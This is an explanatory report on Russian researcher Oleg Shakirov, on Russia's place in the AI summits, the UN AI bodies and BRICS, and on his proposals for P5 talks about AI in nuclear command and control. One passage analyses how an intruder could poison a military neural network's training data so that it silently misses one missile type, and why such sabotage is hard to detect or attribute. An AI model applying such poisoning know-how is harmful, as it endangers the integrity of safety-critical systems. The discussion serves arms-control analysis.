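# Oleg Shakirov on International AI Governance and Russia's Place in It

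## Who is Oleg Shakirov, and what has he said about governing AI?

Oleg Shakirov is a Russian researcher who works on arms control and international cyber policy, which covers how states use computer networks against one another and what rules they accept for doing so. He began publishing on artificial intelligence fairly late. His main text on it, a paper from November 2023, surveys what Russian authors have written about AI in nuclear forces and makes recommendations to the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). His work on international AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and regular talks through which states try to manage AI across borders, therefore began with AI's military uses.

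According to *Shakirov, Oleg I* (2021), a profile by PIR Center, a Moscow think tank that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation, Shakirov graduated from South Ural State University in 2010 and took a master's degree in 2015 at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. From 2016 to 2019 he was an expert on foreign policy and security at the Center for Strategic Research in Moscow. From 2017 he was also PIR Center's contact for a network of think tanks attached to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and in 2018 he worked on the network's project about the future of conventional arms control. By October 2020, when he appeared on Crisis Group's podcast episode *Russian Digital Diplomacy* (2020), he was a senior expert at another Moscow institute, the Center for Advanced Governance. A year later he was consulting for PIR Center,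 working as an analyst at the Russian information-security company SearchInform, and serving as an expert at the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank that the Foreign Ministry helped to found.

The profile *Oleg Shakirov* from the European Leadership Network, a London-based think tank on European security, adds that he spent time at the Russian Diplomatic Academy, which belongs to the Foreign Ministry, and held a visiting post at Tufts University's Fletcher School in autumn 2022. This profile and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Oleg Shakirov* both describe him as a doctoral student at SAIS, but neither is dated. In October 2025 he posted about taking the metro in Washington, which is consistent with the profiles, but his enrolment as of late 2026 is unconfirmed. Several of his former employers are close to the Russian state, but that is not a good reason to read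 official Russian positions into his work.

### Where states discuss AI

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The host government chooses the theme and the guests, who include company executives and researchers as well as ministers. The meeting usually ends in a declaration that each government can choose whether to sign, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the one in Paris. The emphasis has shifted with the hosts, from the dangers of the most capable models at Bletchley towards investment and economic development at the later meetings. Because the series has no charter or fixed membership, it can take up a new problem within months, but a government that isn't invited has no say.

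Every member state has a seat at the United Nations. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body of 39 experts, whose final report in September 2024 included recommendations for a standing scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Scientific Panel's experts assess the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. Neither can impose obligations, so their influence depends on which states, and how many, take the results seriously.

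States also discuss AI in groups with limited membership. BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa but since expanded, matters most for Russia. It has no founding treaty and passes no laws, but its members can agree on a common position and take it to larger forums. In July 2025 their leaders issued a joint statement on AI governance that gave the United Nations the central role. The G7, a group of rich democracies, had already produced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G20, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the OSCE also discuss AI. Sazhinov (2023), in *Fragmentation of Artificial Intelligence International Regulation*, identifies universal, specialised, regional and informal bodies all working on AI rules at once. A government that dislikes the direction of one body can put its effort into another.

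Nearly all of this concerns civilian AI. Resolution 79/325 expressly limits the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military matters. The Group of Governmental Experts handles lethal autonomous weapons, working by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. REAIM, a separate series of summits outside the UN, covers the responsible use of AI in the military domain more broadly. AI in nuclear forces has become a specialism within military AI governance, covered for instance in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025).

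There are practical reasons to govern military and civilian AI separately. Disarmament diplomats negotiate about weapons under treaties and mandates that predate modern AI, while ministries for digital affairs, trade or development handle civilian uses. The legal questions also differ, since judging whether an attack complies with the laws of war is unlike judging whether a chatbot is safe to sell. Secrecy matters even more. A government can let foreign experts examine a commercial model, but it is unlikely to show them its targeting software or missile warning system. Rivals who cannot agree about weapons may still agree about AI in schools and hospitals, as long as the civilian agreement doesn't have to wait for the military one. The obvious weakness of this separation is that the same chips, and often the same models, serve both purposes.

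### The published record

Most of Shakirov's published work is not about AI. In a policy brief published by the European Leadership Network, he proposes a conventional arms control regime for the Baltic region, where both Russia and NATO can now move forces in quickly, to prevent destabilising build-ups and make the sea safer. The Crisis Group podcast covers the Russian Foreign Ministry's move onto digital platforms and the image of Russia it tries to project there.

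Shakirov makes his most developed argument about how states negotiate over a technology in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council on a UN cyber report of March 2021. The report came from an open-ended working group, which any member state may join. By his account, Russia put information security on the UN agenda in 1998, and from 2004 small expert groups of 15 to 25 states discussed it behind closed doors. They agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, but the process broke down in 2017 over how international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The following year the United States and its partners proposed another closed group and Russia proposed an open one. The General Assembly launched both, with 119 votes for the Russian resolution. Representatives of 91 states spoke over the next two years, a third of them from countries that had never been in the closed groups.

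Russian officials hailed the outcome as a triumph. Shakirov also calls it a success, but much of the article is about how little the participants settled. He writes that they reached consensus by setting aside their fundamental disputes, and that the text largely repeated what the closed groups had already agreed. He attributes this partly to the open format. Having more participants gave the existing norms more international weight, but it also pushed the talks towards a common denominator that left out the hard questions.

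He then writes that further progress would depend first on relations between the major powers, since Russia and the United States had set their differences aside for the sake of one document without resolving any of them. He also expects rival forums to put pressure on the working group to deliver tangible results, and reports that in 2020 the Russian resolution attracted fewer votes than in 2018, while the American one attracted more. Finally, he is concerned about the distance between diplomats and the companies that deal with attacks every day. Microsoft was the most active business in the talks, and Kaspersky Lab was the only Russian one to take part.

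Shakirov does not draw a comparison with AI in the article, though AI governance also has an open UN process running alongside invitation-only meetings.

Two later talks also concern cyber diplomacy. Shakirov's slides *Дипломатия и защита критической инфраструктуры от киберугроз* (2021) ("Diplomacy and the protection of critical infrastructure from cyber threats") begin with the Geneva summit of June 2021, where President Biden gave the Russian side a list of 16 sectors, from energy to water supply, that should be off limits to any attack. The slides trace Russian-American talks on information security back to unpublicised consultations between military experts in 1996. By March 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Shakirov sounded gloomier. *Peculiarities of cyberwarfare and cyberdiplomacy were discussed* (2023), PIR Center's report on a seminar in Moscow, quotes him as saying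 that "diplomacy has slowed down". He said that talks continued at the global level, but that many countries, especially Western ones, were focusing on measures agreed among like-minded states, even where others might not accept them.

Eight months later, on 13 November 2023, the European Leadership Network published Shakirov's paper on nuclear forces, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. It is one of four bibliographies that the network commissioned, on Chinese, French, Russian and British perspectives. Other researchers use it as a source on Russian military policy. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) cite Shakirov for the fact that in 2022 the Russian defence ministry adopted a concept for the use of AI in the armed forces.

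The paper appeared less than two weeks after the Bletchley summit, but it is not known what Shakirov thinks of that summit, the later ones in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the High-Level Advisory Body or AI in BRICS. No article, interview, talk or post by him on any of these has turned up in Russian or English, whether at the Russian International Affairs Council, at PIR Center or on his social media.

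### The posts of October 2025

Since then, he has written only a few lines about AI and national power, in posts on the social network Bluesky preserved in a third-party copy of his feed. On 31 October 2025, Shakirov (2025) recommended an article by Yuri Baluyevsky, Chief of the Russian General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov, who directs the Center for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies in Moscow. He called it the most informed Russian view so far on drone warfare and, by extension, digital warfare. In a second post that day, he wrote that the move to digital warfare implies that the power of states and alliances will depend much more on compute (the processing capacity of a country's chips and data centres) than on control of territory or resources. The post ends: "Alas, Russia does and will continue to lag behind in this race."

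That forecast comes from the article, though on its own it reads like Shakirov's. In the English version of *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026) argue that cheap drones and fast networks have made the battlefield transparent. An army that concentrates its troops risks their destruction, and tanks and unguided artillery become much less useful. According to Russian statistics they cite, drones caused more than 70 per cent of military casualties as of early 2025. More advanced drones need satellites, sensors, networks and AI, and progress in all of these depends on computing power. They think AI itself will probably remain secondary for a long time.

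Their closing pages contain both of the claims in Shakirov's second post. They write that computing power, "more than territory or resources, will determine the power of countries and ...". They expect Russia to fall behind the world leaders in the medium term because it lacks competence, production capacity and a large enough market. The wording is so similar, and the two posts appeared so close together, that the second almost certainly summarizes the article.

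His summary is slanted, though. "Alas" is Shakirov's own word, and he leaves out the article's next point, that Russia has the resources and scientific potential to close the gap if it acts quickly. He also turns the article's warning into a flat prediction. Translation may explain some of the difference, since he linked to the Russian text and the English version came out two months later. Still, he probably shares the article's bleakest finding, since he praises the article and repeats that finding with regret but without the consolation. His post is only two sentences long, which is too little to treat as a considered position on Russia's prospects in AI.

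Shakirov also does not say why Russia lags. Baluyevsky and Pukhov blame skills, factories and market size, and want political disagreements put aside while the country catches up. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, blames politics, arguing that technology stagnates where a small circle holds power. Shakirov's post is compatible with either explanation.

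The compute post concerns military strength and proposes no rules. Three days earlier, on 28 October, Shakirov drew attention to a new draft resolution at the United Nations. In it, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico asked the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their command, control and communications systems would remain under human control wherever they incorporated AI. He named the sponsors, quoted the key phrase and linked to the text, but did not say whether he thought the resolution was a good idea.

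## Where does Russia stand in the summits, the UN and BRICS?

Russia signed nothing at the first three AI summits, then endorsed the declaration of the fourth. At the United Nations, it criticised the agreement that announced the new AI bodies, but its Foreign Ministry has since decided to work through those bodies. Russia also belongs to BRICS, whose members share principles on AI but no rules. In 2026 it helped found an AI organisation led by China.

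### The summits

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees last updated the day before the Bletchley Park meeting opened, names 27 foreign governments, including China and Ukraine but not Russia. Russia did not attend, and it was not a party to the Bletchley Declaration, which the attending countries agreed to, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). No public document has turned up that shows whether Britain invited Russia, or whether South Korea and France, the next two hosts, did.

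Russia's part in the Seoul summit is harder to establish because different groups signed different texts. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) names ten countries and the European Union at the leaders' session on 21 May. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists those signatories, and Russia is on neither list. Russia could still have attended without signing. China did so at the ministers' meetings, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), but nothing suggests that a Russian delegation was there.

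Russia did not sign the Paris text either. DW (2025) reported that dozens of countries did, including China. The United States also refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance publicly warned that excessive regulation would deter innovation. Russia is not known to have objected to anything in the text.

Alexander Ignatov (2026), who studies international institutions at the Russian presidential academy RANEPA, compared the AI policies of all ten BRICS members and wrote that Russia had distanced itself from "pro-Western" forums as its relations with the West worsened. He examines the AI summits alongside the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced the code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD, whose partnership with Russia has been frozen for years. His wording implies that Russia chose to stay away from the summits, but the hosts of the first three were all imposing sanctions on Russia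 over Ukraine at the time, so exclusion is at least as likely an explanation.

New Delhi was different, probably in large part because the new host, India, is a BRICS partner that has kept up its relations with Moscow. On the eve of the meeting, OrissaPOST's *Putin aide Maxim Oreshkin to lead Russia at AI Summit* (2026) carried an agency report that Oreshkin would bring a large delegation. He is deputy chief of the Kremlin staff and President Putin's economic aide (Daily Excelsior, *Top Putin aide to lead Russian delegation for AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Russia then endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), as did Ukraine, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text published by India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency, and the Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026) later put the total at 91 countries and organisations.

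Endorsing the declaration committed Russia to very little. The signatories "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a set of principles for reskilling workers, nearly all of them expressly voluntary. They promise to respect national sovereignty, a phrase Moscow likes. The short passage on security mentions voluntary measures led by industry, but not the severe risks that were the subject of the Bletchley summit. Anton Tamarovich (2026), who heads a laboratory on AI trends at HSE University in Moscow, writes for the Russian International Affairs Council that the declaration provides no money or means of sharing computing capacity. He also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, categorically rejected global AI governance. The American government still endorsed the declaration, so Russia's endorsement is weak evidence of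 any commitment.

Tamarovich does see some value in it, because China, Russia and the United States had come together on one platform for the first time. This was a first for the summit series, but all three had already let an American resolution on civilian AI pass by consensus in the General Assembly in March 2024. More usefully, he observes that Russia's domestic approach resembles India's. Russia relies on a voluntary code of ethics for the AI industry and allows more or less experimentation depending on the risk of each use, while India lets its rules develop alongside deployment. The New Delhi text therefore did not call for any change in Russia's domestic policy.

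Anna Abramova, the Russian academic who appears most often in these forums, was also in New Delhi. MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Takes Part in the International India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) presents her as the centre's director and does not place her in Oreshkin's delegation. MGIMO is the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, so she is an academic with close official connections but not a government negotiator. The centre highlights a discussion on the last day about the role of science in AI governance, where Secretary-General Guterres spoke. Guterres also met there with members of the High-Level Advisory Body, on which she had served.

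### The United Nations

Abramova sat on the Advisory Body from its start. MGIMO AI Centre's *Discussion on the Interim report "Governing AI for Humanity"* (2024) calls her a Russian representative, but the body's members served as individual experts, so she could not commit the Russian government to the result. In February 2024 MGIMO brought together federal officials, businesses and research institutes to discuss the interim report. One session covered how new international institutions might affect the Russian AI market. Abramova later presented the final report to a council attached to the upper house of parliament, according to MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Addresses the Federation Council on Global AI Governance*.

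That final report made seven recommendations, which Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, lists in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council. Two of them, the panel and the dialogue, now exist. The other five were an exchange for AI standards, a network to build countries' capacity, a global AI fund, a global system for AI data and an AI office within the UN. A UN-supported network for building AI skills opened in Geneva in July 2026, according to the MGIMO AI Centre (2026), and it resembles the proposed capacity network.

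The Global Digital Compact came after the report and before the new bodies. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, and it took over much of the Advisory Body's plan. According to Martirosyan, Russia made two procedural criticisms, that the drafting had not been transparent and that the new arrangements could displace existing negotiations between states. She also thinks the Advisory Body may have finished in less than a year because of a wish to advance the main recommendations among experts first and so bypass governments, which would have quarrelled over them.

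Russia has an obvious interest in making this objection, because it has more influence where states negotiate every line than where the Secretary-General picks the experts. But the objection has some merit, since a government that first sees a plan when it is nearly finished can do little except accept or reject it. Resolution 79/325 partly addressed the problem, because the General Assembly itself decided how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would work.

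The Panel has 40 members, drawn from across the world's regions, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in a report that must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the first report in July 2026. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, they declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

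The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, open to all 193 UN member states. Plenaries covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers, thought the talks had stayed abstract. They also noted that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

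Russia complained about the Compact but did not abandon these bodies. In December 2025 the Foreign Ministry's board gave them special attention when it set the direction for defending Russian approaches to AI, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). The board also wanted to promote Russian experience and products as a way of helping developing countries, which fits what most governments asked of the Dialogue.

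Abramova was again Russia's visible participant in Geneva. The MGIMO AI Centre reported that she attended a meeting between Guterres and members of the Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel on the first day. She welcomed the UN's involvement and hoped that its commitment to technological equality would "also be reflected in the representation of countries" within its AI bodies. This seems to be a mild complaint that some countries have too few seats, though she did not say which. The day before the Dialogue, she had also discussed trade and competition policy at a UN-organised meeting in the World Trade Organization's headquarters. No statement by the Russian government at the Dialogue has come to light, and Abramova's remarks as an expert cannot be taken as Moscow's position.

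Russia has also been slow to make proposals of its own. Other countries proposed the General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI in Martirosyan's survey. The United States initiated the first, on safe and trustworthy systems, in March 2024. China followed in July with one on capacity-building, and a year later Tajikistan won unanimous support for a resolution on AI in Central Asia, which included a plan for a regional centre in Dushanbe. Russia has mostly reacted to other governments' drafts on civilian AI, whereas it started the UN talks on cyber security and long shaped their format.

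### BRICS and the Chinese-led organisation

BRICS has no AI regulator and isn't building one. The leaders' 2025 statement on AI governance, adopted at their Rio de Janeiro summit, was their first on that subject alone. Ignatov identifies its central principle as every state's right to benefit from AI, with priority for digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over its own data, infrastructure and technology. Sergey Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister who handles BRICS, called the statement a milestone, but said that no common BRICS rules on AI had taken shape and that it was too early to speak of a single framework. According to Digital Watch's summary of his remarks, *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*, the members are trying to bring their national positions and principles closer together.

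*Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation*, an article in a Russian university journal, describes the same facts more favorably. It uses the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus" to argue that states with different systems can agree on a general principle because each interprets it to suit its own interests. The article traces how "sovereignty" in BRICS declarations changed from a general political term in 2020 to one tied to technology by 2025. It also argues that such legally non-binding agreements let the members act together in larger forums without giving up control at home.

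The theory explains well why the Rio statement was possible, but it also shows how little the statement settles. China and Brazil can both endorse digital sovereignty even though China enforces strict rules on where data may be stored and Brazil is still drafting its AI law. They can leave that difference unaddressed until BRICS tries to write a common standard. The article's own proposals, including faster mutual recognition of certificates and a joint language model for the languages of developing countries, would test whether the members can agree on specifics.

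The members also have competing commitments outside BRICS. In Ignatov's list of each country's main AI partners, the United States appears for six of the ten members (Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Egypt), while Russia appears for only three (China, India and Iran). Brazil is also a candidate to join the OECD, and Ignatov thinks its leaders want to adapt early to the norms that Western-leaning forums are producing. Russia's partnership with India is one of its more practical ones. The two governments have an understanding on standards for digital tools in health care and farming, and may promote joint positions at the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

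Russia has its own project, the AI Alliance Network, which Putin announced in December 2024. It is meant to link national AI associations and development institutions in BRICS countries and elsewhere. The associations can arrange research and business contacts but cannot commit their governments to rules.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is more ambitious. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and governments signed the founding agreement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference there in July 2026. The Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) named Russia and China among 27 founding countries, while Tanner and colleagues count 29 signatories. RT published its story on the first day of the conference, so late signatures may account for the difference.

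Oreshkin told RT that Russia was ready to offer other members its experience and products, especially in cyber security, where he said constant attacks had made Russian defences very advanced. He also accused Western countries of keeping their AI models secret, unlike Moscow or Beijing, in the hope of "technological colonisation". The accusation is too sweeping. Tamarovich describes how the developers of India's Sarvam, one of the models on show at New Delhi, had adapted an open model from the French company Mistral to local languages. Oreshkin's offer does show that Russia wants the organisation to bring it customers and partners in countries wary of dependence on American firms. China wants customers and partners in the same countries, and it has the organisation's headquarters and much more computing power.

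### How much weight Russia carries

Russia has one vote in the General Assembly, like every other member, and BRICS cannot adopt a common position without its agreement. Influence over AI also depends on what a country can build or withhold. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the Scientific Panel's first report attributes about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 per cent to China, which leaves about 10 per cent for Russia and all other countries combined. Estimates of Russia's position within that group vary widely.

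Kiselev, an economist, denied in July 2026 that Russia is a contender. He looks at the conditions for building technology companies. Spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. The stock market was worth 45 per cent of GDP in 2020, compared with 80 per cent in China and 195 per cent in the United States. He describes GigaChat, the best-known Russian chatbot, as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state. The most successful technology businesses founded by Russians have moved abroad, including Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands and sells AI computing power to Microsoft. These are reasonable indicators of whether Russia could produce a company like OpenAI, but they don't measure how good Russian models are, and the stock market figures are old.

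Ivan Oseledets (2026), director of the Moscow AI institute AIRI, gave a very different answer that October in an interview in the partner section of the business newspaper *Vedomosti*. He put China about half a year behind the United States and Russia a few months behind China, and said Russia could catch up with China by the end of 2027. He was comparing their ability to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products run on. By his rough estimate, the number of Russian specialists in the field has grown tenfold since 2021.

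Oseledets, who runs one of the institutes whose progress he is judging, cites no common test for the gap of a few months, and the results he does give are narrower. CADENA, a system that AIRI's researchers built with the state-owned bank Sber, reconstructs an editable computer model of a machine part from a scan. It scored 91 per cent on one measure, against 71 per cent for leading foreign general models. A family of small Russian models that answer questions about a supplied text matched systems two to six times their size. Oseledets warns that such comparisons hold only for particular tasks and tests. The results are good evidence that Russia has capable researchers, but poor evidence that its general models are close to China's.

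The two men could both be partly right. A country with strong mathematicians can follow published methods and train a respectable model some months after the leaders, yet have few foreign customers and no company that others depend on. The parity forecast is much harder to accept. Ignatov, who wrote his study under a Russian state research assignment and has no evident reason to exaggerate the country's weaknesses, finds Russian computing critically dependent on imported equipment. Domestic component makers can't meet demand, power is getting scarce in the big cities where most of the data centres are, and he calls the shortage of specialists a strategic risk. Oseledets' answer to limited computing power is to concentrate on smaller models and more efficient methods. That could narrow the gap on some tasks, but he gives no reason in his interview to think China would stop advancing meanwhile.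 On computing power, the pessimism of Shakirov's 2025 post is therefore better supported than the forecast that Russia will catch up.

Smaller models may be enough for some of what Russia wants to do abroad. A health ministry in a developing country does not need the world's best system to sort patient records, and governments asked for capacity-building above everything else before the Geneva meeting. If Russia can supply useful tools on good terms, it will gain support in the UN and the new organisation in Shanghai, and some influence over how those bodies distribute training and technology. It will still have very little influence over the most advanced systems, which American and Chinese companies build. Governments discussed those systems at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, but Russia did not sign the resulting statements.

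## What cooperation on AI did Shakirov propose?

Russia has little influence over the most advanced AI systems, but it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so an agreement on AI in nuclear forces would mean little without Russia. Shakirov's November 2023 paper is about that use of AI. Its eight recommendations to the P5 are mostly that the five governments define terms, study problems and meet. None would limit the AI that a state may put into its nuclear forces. They concern the risk of nuclear war rather than AI governance in general.

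The paper belongs to a project on AI and strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms. The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the project, according to the European Leadership Network's *AI-enabled Decision Making*. According to the project's final report, Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), Shakirov and the researchers who wrote the other country studies presented their findings at a first workshop. At a second workshop, experts from all five states played through crises in which they believed an adversary was using AI in its nuclear command system.

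### Two Russian literatures

The paper is an annotated bibliography, in which Shakirov collected publications and summarised their arguments. He relied mainly on military journals for the support functions of nuclear forces, early warning, and nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems a state uses to give, pass on and verify orders to its nuclear forces). He used international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. The European Leadership Network's summary describes two expert communities that only occasionally overlap. Military authors concentrate on technical matters, while international relations scholars see the same problems in diplomatic and political terms. Shakirov added remarks by officials and practitioners where they helped.

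This method shows what Russians were willing to publish, not what the Russian armed forces have installed. A journal article may describe a working system or only an officer's idea, and the defence ministry has kept its 2022 concept for military AI secret. The survey is also three years old. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports, for example, that the Russian military began systematically collecting data on drone operations and strike results in 2025.

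Much of the military writing concerns routine work. Anonymous study notes on the European Leadership Network paper give the most detail, but they are second-hand, so their figures need some caution. They describe a 2015 proposal to automate logistics for mobile intercontinental missiles. Its goals, set for a mathematical model and not measured in a missile unit, were to process information 2.8 times faster, make decisions 1.3 times faster and double the chance of getting an order through during nuclear or electronic warfare. A 2018 proposal would use a neural network to predict how long parts of a missile system will last, and its authors first tried it on air conditioning equipment. Other authors wanted AI to manage communications traffic, check identities or help guard launch sites.

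Early warning is more sensitive, because a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch. According to the notes, one officer argues that people can no longer process the volume of modern radar imagery and that neural networks should do it. Yury Anoshko, who heads a company in the early-warning field, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults in radar stations but, citing the film *Terminator*, insists that people make any decision based on the warning data. The notes also mention that Russian equipment automatically detected a launch from North Korea in March 2022. Extracts from the European Leadership Network paper support this account and describe how staff analysed the missile's flight before making the final decision that the launch was real.

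The military authors broadly agree that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, calls the system that delivers launch orders "automated" but not "automatic", meaning that it cannot act without human input. He also rejects the idea that better AI will make duty crews unnecessary.

However, the consensus might not last. According to the notes, Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian nuclear expert, considers fully automated retaliation technically feasible and thinks that delegating the decision to machines could return to the agenda if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. As a partial precedent, Saltini recounts that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic system but built a semi-automatic one, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack, it could pass launch authority to commanders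 on the ground.

International relations writers are more concerned with how AI could upset the balance between states. Some fear that American cruise missiles could fly in very low, coordinated swarms and destroy Russian nuclear weapons before Russia could use them. Vadim Kozyulin argued in 2018 that AI blurs the line between nuclear and conventional missions. Writers also disagreed about Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, which one thought would start an arms race at sea and another thought would add little to deterrence. Karasev (2020) reports that many experts wanted theories of strategic stability to account for AI and other information technologies.

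According to the notes' summary, researchers at the defence ministry thought AI might either produce a "universal" deterrence that brings absolute strategic stability or create an illusion of superiority that leads a state into unintended escalation.

### Terms, fears and meetings

Shakirov's first recommendation is a glossary of AI terms. He thinks the lack of a common language complicates discussion both within and between governments, and suggests adding an AI section to the glossary of nuclear terms that the P5 already share. Saltini found the same confusion over terms among arms control experts at the project's workshops. Karakayev's distinction would be a good test case, although Shakirov's recommendation does not mention it. In everyday English, an "automated" launch system sounds like one that fires by itself, which is the opposite of what Karakayev meant. A glossary could prevent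 a false alarm over that kind of translation problem.

He calls his second proposal "fear-mapping". Debates about AI and nuclear weapons, he writes, are "infected with fears of the worst possible scenarios", such as a nuclear war set off by an error in an AI system or an attack on one. States would list every fear they have about AI in nuclear command and decision-making, analyse each one and work out how to avoid the danger. The list could include automated threat detection, shorter decision times and autonomous weapons, which *Waltzing into uncertainty*, an article on AI in nuclear decision-making, names as sources of miscalculation.

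To illustrate with an example that is not Shakirov's, a government might fear that software will mistake a harmless rocket for an attack. For this to cause a war, the software must get it wrong, the officers on duty must believe it, no other sensor may contradict it and a leader must order a launch. Listing these steps shows where a safeguard would help most. Participants in the project's crisis exercises wanted separate warning systems that do not depend on the same AI data, which would stop the process at the third step. The drawback of fear-mapping is that a government that describes its fears honestly also shows its rivals where it feels weak. Saltini adopted fear-mapping in her recommendations, credited Shakirov and proposed that a UN body collect the results.

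The last item on his list is regular exchanges. The P5 would agree to meet regularly on AI in nuclear command and decision-making, which would give them a place to work on his other proposals. They would also try to bring in people who work with AI, which Shakirov expects to make the talks more substantive. He had raised a similar concern about the UN cyber talks in 2021. Finding the right people would be difficult because engineers who know a state's nuclear systems usually can't discuss them with foreigners. Engineers from commercial laboratories don't know those systems, but they can talk more freely and could explain how models fail, which is probably what diplomats most need to learn.

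### Extending the rule against interference

Shakirov's third recommendation is the only one that points towards a prohibition. In the arms control agreements of 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States accepted that each would use its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, to check the other's compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. Later treaties repeated the promise. Shakirov notes that experts have more recently considered widening it to mention cyber attacks explicitly, cover non-military assets in space and include more countries. He wants states to discuss whether the idea could also apply to AI used in nuclear forces, for instance by deciding which types of target should be off limits to cyber attacks.

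He does not work out how such a rule would operate, and the example and analysis that follow are not his. Suppose that two rivals each use a neural network to sort radar signals into missiles, satellites and noise before an officer sees them. Besides protecting the radar, the agreement would have to bar each side from altering the other's network, its training data or the channel that delivers its updates. It would probably name functions, such as warning of a missile attack, because a list of particular computers would help an attacker find them.

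A breach would be much harder to notice than interference with a satellite. Operators can usually tell when a satellite is jammed because they lose the signal, but a neural network can go on working normally after someone has tampered with it. If an intruder added false examples to its training data, it might miss one kind of missile and get everything else right, and its owners might not find out until such a missile was in the air.

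Even if a model produced a strange result, engineers would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake. Saltini explains that the internal workings of deep-learning models are largely opaque and that the models can give wrong answers with high confidence even when no one has tampered with them. Developers also have to rely on synthetic data, which may contain errors, because there have been so few real nuclear crises.

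Proving who did it would be harder still. An attacker can operate through computers in a third country or through a supplier's software. To convince anyone else, the victim might have to show code and records from one of its most secret systems, and might decide to keep quiet instead. An intruder who has entered a network to copy a model may also be able to change it, so the defender would know that someone had broken in but not what they intended.

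This uncertainty is dangerous because, as Saltini notes, Russian doctrine treats an attack on the nuclear command system as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. A rule could still be useful without reliable verification. It would give a government a reason to turn down a risky cyber operation, and both sides an agreed basis for asking about an intrusion before they retaliated. But neither side could safely relax its defences just because the other had signed.

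According to Saltini, China has made a similar-sounding proposal that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets. Shakirov's idea would protect AI from attack rather than restrict its use as a weapon, so a state could accept either proposal without the other.

### Risks from outside the command system

Two of the recommendations deal with AI that has no direct role in a launch decision. In one, Shakirov asks states to explore how AI in auxiliary systems could affect functions critical to nuclear command and control, and how to reduce the risks. The Russian literature illustrates these risks. If logistics software sent mobile launchers to the wrong place, or a maintenance model wrongly reported that many missiles were out of order, leaders in a crisis could believe they had fewer usable weapons than they did, and might feel pressure to act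 early.

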